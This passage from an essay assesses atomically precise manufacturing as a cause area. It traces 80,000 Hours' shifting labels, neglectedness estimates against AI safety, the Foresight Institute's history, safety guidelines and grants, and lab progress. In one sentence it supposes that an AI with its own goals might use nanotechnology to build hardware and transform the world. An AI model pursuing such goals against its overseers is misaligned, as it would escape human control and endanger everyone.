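Hilton then gave five reasons why APM might not be a high priority, including the doubt about feasibility and the concern that it might be too early for anyone to affect how the technology turns out. Snodin had called the second a reasonable position but disagreed, because so few people had looked that nobody could be sure there was nothing useful to do. He added that APM was arguably a more plausible blueprint for advanced nanotechnology than machine learning was for human-level AI. Progress in machine learning since 2022 has made that comparison less convincing.

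Hilton also repeated Open Philanthropy's argument about warning signs, giving the example of companies forming to develop APM. Snodin mostly accepted the argument but saw two problems. Some of the work has to happen in sequence, since new people need time to learn the subject and a new field needs time to settle its concepts. And if advanced nanotechnology arrives within 20 years, progress will probably have been surprisingly fast, so there would be least warning in the cases that someone planning in 2022 had most reason to prepare for. These are good objections, but they support careful monitoring, which is roughly what Snodin recommended, more than a large research effort.

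There was also a risk of doing harm, because publicity might attract developers and clumsy early research might put better people off. A commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours had weighed this before publishing an article for a general audience. Snodin had suggested that researchers might need to keep some of their findings within a trusted circle. A commenter at NanoLab, a group that wants to develop APM quickly, replied angrily that Snodin was ignoring the billions of people the technology could help.

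Hilton's remaining reason was that other problems might be more pressing. He knew of more concrete ways to reduce the risk of pandemics, and he thought nuclear weapons and transformative AI were more likely to threaten humanity's existence. Only this one of his five reasons directly compares APM with other problems. The other four make APM look less promising, but ranking it below AI also requires a judgement of how promising AI is.

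### Changing labels and a new focus

80,000 Hours listed "atomic scale manufacturing" among its "potential highest priorities" in 2020. It compiled the list from six advisers' suggestions and its own research, and said these problems might be as pressing as its top ones but that it had not investigated them enough to know. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2020) still reported the label as "potential highest priority area" in 2022. Hilton's profile changed the label to "Potentially top depending on fit", and 80,000 Hours had changed it to "Sometimes recommended" by December 2025.

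Each label sounds less enthusiastic than the one before, but 80,000 Hours published no new finding about APM to explain the last change. The December 2025 version has the same arguments and estimates as the 2022 version, and its one-paragraph summary is almost unchanged since 2020, before Snodin and Hilton had written anything about APM. "Sometimes recommended" may be little more than a new name for the same tier.

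The larger change came in April 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can compete with people at almost all intellectual work. It would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. Older articles would stay online, perhaps less prominently, and staff would judge new topics by how much the work would help AI go well.

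80,000 Hours revised its list of problems that June. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* describes a single ranking with a new entry near the top on AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of one or more countries. 80,000 Hours also moved nuclear weapons into the entry on great power conflict and grouped more speculative problems that AI might create or worsen under "emerging challenges". The announcement does not mention APM.

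APM has not returned to the main list since. Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reproduced the list's nine entries in January, from power-seeking AI at the top to climate change at the bottom, and APM was not one of them. In June 2026 the menu on 80,000 Hours' site listed seven core problems and six emerging priorities, again without APM. 80,000 Hours has warned that its views on problems unrelated to AI will probably go out of date, because it no longer investigates them. APM's absence is therefore very little evidence about the technology itself.

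### Why neglect did not lift APM above AI

Hilton reported Snodin's estimate that around one full-time equivalent person was working on nanotechnology strategy in 2022. That figure is at the top end of what Snodin's post supports. Snodin counted 0 to 0.5 full-time people among effective altruists over the previous five years, plus 0.2 to 0.6 at the Foresight Institute. A commenter on Hilton's profile understood that Snodin had stopped working on APM and had no particular plans to resume. Snodin guessed that developers, who had more resources, were spending $10 million to $100 million a year on fairly well-directed work, at least ten times Phoenix's 2014 estimate for APM.

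80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals, and containing them if they don't), and that only tens work on each of many other AI risks. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, and estimates that a few thousand work on the most important AI risks, counting those at organisations that don't call their work "AI safety".

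By these counts, which are a few years apart, about a thousand times as many people work on AI alignment and control as on preparing for APM. A common rule of thumb is that the value of an extra worker falls in proportion to the number of people already working on the problem. By that rule, APM has a thousandfold advantage in neglectedness, so AI can rank higher only if its scale and tractability, combined, are more than a thousand times APM's.

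80,000 Hours has not published such a calculation, but Snodin's figures supply part of it. He thought transformative AI by 2040 was 8 to 16 times as likely as advanced nanotechnology arriving by then without it. Even at 16 times, the severity of the danger and the chance of doing something about it would together have to favor AI by a further factor of more than 60. That is a large factor, but not an absurd one, given that 80,000 Hours can't tell whether APM would be good or bad and is "pretty unsure" how to reduce the risks.

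The rule of thumb is also weakest when a field has only one worker. A lone researcher has no colleagues to check the work and may have no policymaker who wants to hear about it. The advantage also shrinks quickly. With four full-time people, which is Snodin's five-year target, it would fall to 250.

I suspect the ranking depended more on how few people the problem had room for. Hilton thought that at least two or three people should work on APM full-time. (Snodin's minimum was the same number at half-time.) A problem with room for a couple of scientists can be the best choice for them and still not belong near the top of a list written for a large readership, as 80,000 Hours' list is. "Potentially top depending on fit" describes such a problem quite well.

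AI-enabled power grabs differed from APM in urgency. 80,000 Hours thought AGI might arrive within a decade and make such power grabs possible, whereas Snodin's median date for advanced nanotechnology, assuming it is possible at all, was around 2110. A lack of known solutions can't fully explain APM's lower ranking, because 80,000 Hours put AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list when only a handful of people were working on them, and it admitted that it did not yet have well-developed career advice for all its new AI topics. It has also said that it is relatively open to problems where nobody is sure what would help.

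### If AI gets to APM first

That gap in timing depends on human scientists doing the research. Hilton acknowledged that automated research might bring APM much sooner. But he thought automated research would itself transform the world, so it was unclear whether current work on developing APM would still be relevant. Snodin made a similar argument about strategy research. He suggested that planning for the period after transformative AI might be close to impossible, but he was not at all confident of this.

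The argument is convincing for laboratory work, where a team might spend ten years learning to place molecules, only for AI systems to repeat and surpass its results in months. It is less convincing for laws and treaties, because governments would still have to agree on who may own a nanofactory and what it may make, and faster science would not by itself make them negotiate faster. In 2020, 80,000 Hours reasoned similarly about outer space. It argued that early work on space governance made sense although settlement looked far off, partly because treaties are hard to renegotiate and partly because AI or atomic-scale manufacturing might bring settlement sooner. Space governance is still among its emerging priorities.

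Faster research would also leave less warning. 80,000 Hours' career guide cites an estimate by Forethought, a research group in Oxford, that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. At that pace, the 88 years between Snodin's post and his median date of 2110 would shrink to less than nine, and a three-year gap between warning signs would shrink to about four months. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because APM needs experiments as well as ideas, and the same guide predicts that AI scientists would soon be limited by their inability to handle physical equipment. Still, Snodin named AI-accelerated research as one of the main reasons his expectation of a long, obvious build-up could be wrong.

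His estimate of 4–5% now looks dated for the same reason. It included a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and he invited readers to substitute their own number. Raising the 16% to 50% lifts the AI part of the estimate from 3% to 10%. Earlier AI would also leave more years before 2040 for nanotechnology to follow, so his 40% might need to rise too. Anyone who expects powerful AI soon should therefore think APM more likely by 2040 than Snodin did, but be less confident that present research on APM will affect what happens.

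This makes APM partly an AI problem, and 80,000 Hours has come to treat it as one. Its article *Catastrophic AI misuse* names APM as a possible new weapons technology that AI could help people invent "far sooner" than they otherwise would. The article focuses mainly on biological weapons and gives APM a single sentence, but the general fear that new weapons might appear faster than governments can build safeguards applies to both. Snodin thought an AI with goals of its own might also use advanced nanotechnology itself, to build better hardware and rapidly transform the physical world. Aird noticed in 2021 that nanotechnology often came up in discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, as a tool that such an AI might use.

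Most of the safeguards that 80,000 Hours proposes for misuse apply to the AI systems themselves. Governments could license the most advanced models, restrict exports of the chips that run them, and hold developers liable for foreseeable harm. Developers could limit who has access to dangerous capabilities. These measures would cover APM without anyone having to study it separately, which is a reason to work on AI instead. For biology, 80,000 Hours also proposes a safeguard outside the AI system: companies would screen orders for synthetic DNA before making it. It suggests no equivalent for APM. Designing one would first require finding out which materials, instruments or steps a builder could not do without, and the study of bottlenecks that Snodin had proposed could be a start.

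## The Foresight Institute's move from nanotechnology to a mix of nanotechnology and AI safety (1986 to 2026)

The Foresight Institute is decades older than effective altruism, and it has both promoted nanotechnology and worried about it from the start. Its founders came to nanotechnology through an interest in space settlement. Peterson and Drexler met as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, when many young environmentalists hoped that people could live in space and take less from the Earth. In *Christine Peterson on the ’80s futurist movement* (Wiblin, 2017), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Peterson said that space had proved extremely expensive to start on, whereas nanotechnology grew out of chemistry, which needs far less money. She spent about five years in an ordinary job, partly to support the writing of *Engines of Creation*.

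Peterson and Drexler started a non-profit rather than going into a laboratory because they wanted the public to hear about the benefits and military uses of nanotechnology before anyone built it. When Wiblin asked whether that work had been premature, Peterson replied that nobody could ever know, because there was no way to run a control.

### Safety rules for molecular machines

In February 1999 Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines. The participants were encouraged by the US government's guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded biologists had followed voluntarily. They were still debating whether their own draft was ready for wide publication when the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read warning about self-replicating technologies in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy thought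 humanity should give up such technologies altogether. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) records that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama later joined him in calling for a moratorium. Foresight invited Joy to its next discussion, where he suggested using insurance requirements to give developers a reason to comply.

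The version that the Foresight Institute published in 2000 includes these rules:

- No artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment.
- Devices should depend on a fuel or an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside.
- A self-copying device that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint and the device cannot evolve.
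- Replicating systems should leave audit trails.
- Developers should share the means of development only with responsible people who have agreed to the guidelines, though anyone could have the finished products.

These engineering ideas are probably the closest thing APM has had to a technical safety agenda, but most of them guard against accidents. Jacobstein (2006), in the sixth draft of *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, thought the main risk lay in what people would choose to make, a view Drexler later shared. He conceded that a sophisticated adversary could get around most guidelines. He proposed a technological "immune system" that would find and disable hostile devices, but warned that an attacker might reprogram it to attack itself.

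Under the sixth draft, professionals, companies and governments would score their own compliance from 0 to 5. Self-scoring might help a careful laboratory, but it would do little to stop a government that wanted an arsenal. Jacobstein also reported that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made it hard to win acceptance for the guidelines.

### Small budgets and an unclaimed prize

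Foresight's best-known programme is the set of awards named after the physicist Richard Feynman that it has given since 1993. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* page lists two annual awards of $5,000, one for the theoretical work and one for the experimental work that has recently done most to advance molecular manufacturing, and $1,000 for a student. David Baker, who won in 2004, and Fraser Stoddart, who won in 2007, both later received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, though neither had built anything like a nanofactory. Foresight also offers a still unclaimed $250,000 prize to the first team to demonstrate both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a working nanoscale computing device.

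Open Philanthropy's website has a copy of the Foresight Institute's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013, the year before Open Philanthropy began its interviews on APM. The return shows that Foresight had no employees and spent only $209,328, including about $79,000 on conferences and education, $44,000 on policy and $22,500 on prizes. Its revenue was $814,135, which was unusually high. ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, which compiles the tax filings, lists revenue of $182,511 for the year before and $223,038 for the year after. Anyone using the 2013 revenue to judge how crowded the field was would overstate Foresight's work about fourfold, and that work covered much more than the risks of APM.

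### What Peterson thought most urgent in 2017

By the time Peterson spoke to Wiblin, she thought AI would probably arrive before nanotechnology. People at Foresight had argued 20 or 30 years earlier about which would come first without settling the question, but money and talent were now pouring into AI. Foresight had just brought most of the AI safety groups together for a workshop, where some participants saw a non-trivial chance of artificial general intelligence within 10 years.

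Peterson said that anyone planning for nanotechnology in a world that already has general AI has to "solve the AGI problem first", and "we're nowhere near that". Wiblin suggested keeping a few people on nanotechnology in case the order turned out to be wrong. Peterson agreed that a sensible society would do so, but thought too few people were working even on the major risks, and wanted to fix that first. Her view is striking because she was a founder of the organisation that had done most to promote nanotechnology, and had good reason to want more people in the field. Her argument was about order and staffing, so it isn't evidence that APM is infeasible or harmless.

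She described insecure computers as the immediate danger. She expected that within a few years software would be able to find security flaws automatically and take down the systems that deliver food, water and electricity. She called this a huge catastrophic risk, though not an existential one. She thought patching would not be enough and the world would have to move to systems designed for security from the beginning. Her example was seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers had mathematically proved correct.

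### AI safety grants

Foresight has since become much larger. ProPublica gives its revenue as $501,957 in 2020 and $9,356,634 in 2024, when it spent $3,749,519. The Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) promised $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year for AI safety alone, more than the whole organisation had spent in 2024 and over 20 times what it had spent in 2013. Individual grants typically ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000, in four areas:

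- computer security for AI systems and critical infrastructure;
- neurotechnology, to help people keep up with AI or to make AI more like a human mind and easier to understand;
- safe cooperation among many AI systems and people;
- tools that automate research and forecasting.

The programme applied the neglectedness test within AI safety, excluding general alignment research on the grounds that many other funders already supported it. The first area follows directly from Peterson's worries in 2017. Foresight's past grantees include Gernot Heiser, one of the scientists behind seL4.

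The programme also excluded nanotechnology, but Foresight still funded it. A notice on the Effective Altruism website, *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, shows that in 2025 Foresight offered separate grants in molecular nanotechnology, neurotechnology and longevity.

### The nodes and the October 2026 call

Foresight then brought these subjects under one programme. To mark its fortieth anniversary, it announced two "AI nodes", in San Francisco and Berlin, that would offer researchers money, office space and computing power. It listed seven fields, with AI for molecular nanotechnology last. The planned opening date was 1 April 2026, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. A partner group has since started a third node in Cape Town. Foresight wants the nodes to counter both the danger that AI may give people the means to destroy civilisation and the danger that it may concentrate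 power in a few hands.

The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* sets out the call for proposals that closed on 31 October 2026:

| Part | Areas |
| --- | --- |
| I. Local compute | Computing hardware that individuals or communities own and control |
| II. Coordination and accountability | Supercollaboration and decentralised alignment; human empowerment; AI insurance and open governance |
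| III. AI-first science | Automated nanotechnology; whole-brain emulation; replacement, enhancement and biostasis |

Biostasis means preserving organs or whole people so that doctors can revive them later. Grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000. Foresight says a good transition to advanced AI would make the third part's work possible, so its plan puts nanotechnology after AI, as Peterson did in 2017.

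The Foresight Institute's term "automated nanotechnology" refers to using AI to design, simulate and assemble molecular machines, and to building laboratory tools that run an experiment, measure the result and choose the next step. On its *AI-first science* page, the institute also welcomes "defensive applications and safety frameworks for advanced nanotechnology", and lists prototypes or roadmaps for defence as one of three example deliverables.

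Foresight's criteria fit nanotechnology awkwardly. It judges every proposal partly on how much it would reduce existential risk from AI, and on whether it can make meaningful progress within one to three years. Foresight explains that whole-brain emulation might reduce AI risk by providing a human-like intelligence as an alternative to misaligned AI, but it doesn't explain how nanotechnology would reduce that risk. A better simulator for molecular gears, for example, might be excellent science without reducing AI risk. Foresight uses the same criteria for all seven areas, so it may apply them loosely to nanotechnology.

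Foresight lists its grantees without amounts, so it is hard to tell how it divides its money between AI and nanotechnology. Of 30 people and organisations under "previously funded", only Dean Thomas, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, also appears on Foresight's *Nanotechnology* page, as a speaker on "machines making machines". Most of the others work on AI, computer security or the brain. Foresight also supports seven nanotechnology fellows a year. Granted AI, a grant-search site, reproduces terms from an earlier round that offered about $3 million a year, with larger grants for AI safety and smaller ones for nanotechnology and longevity. In the October call, nanotechnology is among the areas due to get the larger grants. AI therefore almost certainly gets most of the money, but nanotechnology's position within the programme seems to have improved during 2026.

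### Is this "Nanotechnology's Spring"?

Foresight justifies the new interest by claiming that progress is accelerating, which it calls "Nanotechnology's Spring". It credits better scanning probe microscopes, protein engineering, DNA origami and simulation tools. It does not cite a particular result for any of them.

The Foresight Institute (2025) gave that year's experimental prize to Ben Feringa, who won a Nobel Prize in 2016, for work that included the first light-powered rotary molecular motor. The theory prize went to Nicola Marzari for computational methods for predicting the properties of new materials. Both achievements matter to anyone who wants molecular machines, but they reflect decades of work, so we can learn little from them about what changed in 2025 or 2026.

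*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reviewed the laboratory work shortly before the claimed spring. It can't rule out a later breakthrough, but it shows how large one would have to be.

Positional assembly comes closest to Drexler's idea. Researchers can use the tip of a scanning probe microscope to pattern a hydrogen-coated silicon surface atom by atom, and make wires and logic gates. Related methods place single phosphorus atoms in silicon for experimental quantum computers. Peterson told Wiblin that the debate over atomic precision ended once an experiment showed that people could place atoms, but the experiment showed only that this was possible. The microscope is vastly larger than what it makes, works on one small area at a time, and cannot make another microscope. A nanofactory would need huge numbers of tiny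 devices working in parallel, in three dimensions and with many kinds of molecule.

DNA nanotechnology is much better at making things in large numbers. Shvydun and colleagues describe boxes, gears and rotors made of folded DNA, and a very small batch yields about 10^12 copies. At roughly 5 million atomic mass units each, those copies would weigh about 8 millionths of a gram, so making 1 kg would take over 100 million batches. Bigger vats could help with that, but precision is a harder problem. A typical flat piece has around 200 points where a chemist can attach something, spread over 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres. The points are therefore 6 or 7 nanometres apart, which leaves room for dozens of atoms in each gap. DNA nanotechnology also lacks a machine to steer reactive molecules into place.

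AI has probably helped most with proteins. Baker won his 2024 Nobel Prize for computational protein design, and AI programs can now propose amino-acid sequences that should fold into a chosen shape. This fits Drexler's preferred route through soft machines. But ribosomes, in living cells or extracts from them, still make the proteins. Nobody has turned designed proteins into a general-purpose assembler or gone from soft machines to a dry nanofactory, a step Richard Jones could not see how to make in 2014.

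All three routes run into errors as products get larger, and Shvydun and colleagues call scaling up a huge barrier. If each step in building a block succeeds 99.9% of the time and nothing corrects the failures, a block that needs 1,000 steps will come out perfect 37% of the time. With 10,000 steps, fewer than one block in 20,000 will. AI can suggest better designs and perhaps better ways to detect mistakes, but a factory still needs reliable chemistry.

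I think the claim is reasonable if "spring" means better tools and renewed interest, but unsupported if it means that a nanofactory is near. Foresight comes close to admitting this in its call, where it describes today's applications as "toy problems" and says the work that would combine the separate approaches into useful molecular machines is still missing.

### Should anyone speed it up?

Foresight hopes nanofactories will bring much the same benefits that Hilton listed. It thinks the field is stuck because the work crosses too many disciplines for universities and is too early for investors. A small grant might therefore fund work that nobody else would.

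The guidelines make an older argument, that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the remaining 0.01% to develop the technology without competition from responsible people. Jacobstein added that a ban would be harder to enforce than controls on nuclear weapons, because nanofactories could run on carbon, which is everywhere. He also feared that strict rules would drive research underground. These are good reasons to doubt a ban but weaker reasons to subsidise development, because the argument assumes that a rival would otherwise develop the technology first. Snodin saw no field on track to build advanced nanotechnology and put the chance of it arriving by 2040 at 4–5%. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether faster progress was desirable, and Bostrom thought it would probably increase existential risk.

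Foresight's open-source rule requires grantees to publish their code, data and other outputs, whereas under the guidelines of 2000, developers were supposed to prevent the unplanned spread of their designs and technical capabilities. Openness is probably harmless at the present stage, and it lets other people check the work. It would be much more worrying if a grantee found a reliable way to make molecular machines copy themselves, and the call mentions no exception for dangerous results.

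The small size of the grants limits both their benefit and their danger. Marblestone estimated in 2016 that substantial progress towards a molecular 3D printer would cost about $50 million, and a $100,000 grant is 0.2% of that. A good grant could still attract larger funders, and Foresight presumably hopes it will.

Peterson, now the Foresight Institute's interim president, told Wiblin in 2017 that she did not know whether technology in general should move faster or slower. She wanted defensive technologies to move faster than offensive ones, and thought the way to do this was to "throw money at" the defensive ones "specifically". In its October call, Foresight invites defensive work on nanotechnology but reserves no money for it. Reviews take about three months, so Foresight will probably choose its grantees around the end of January 2027.
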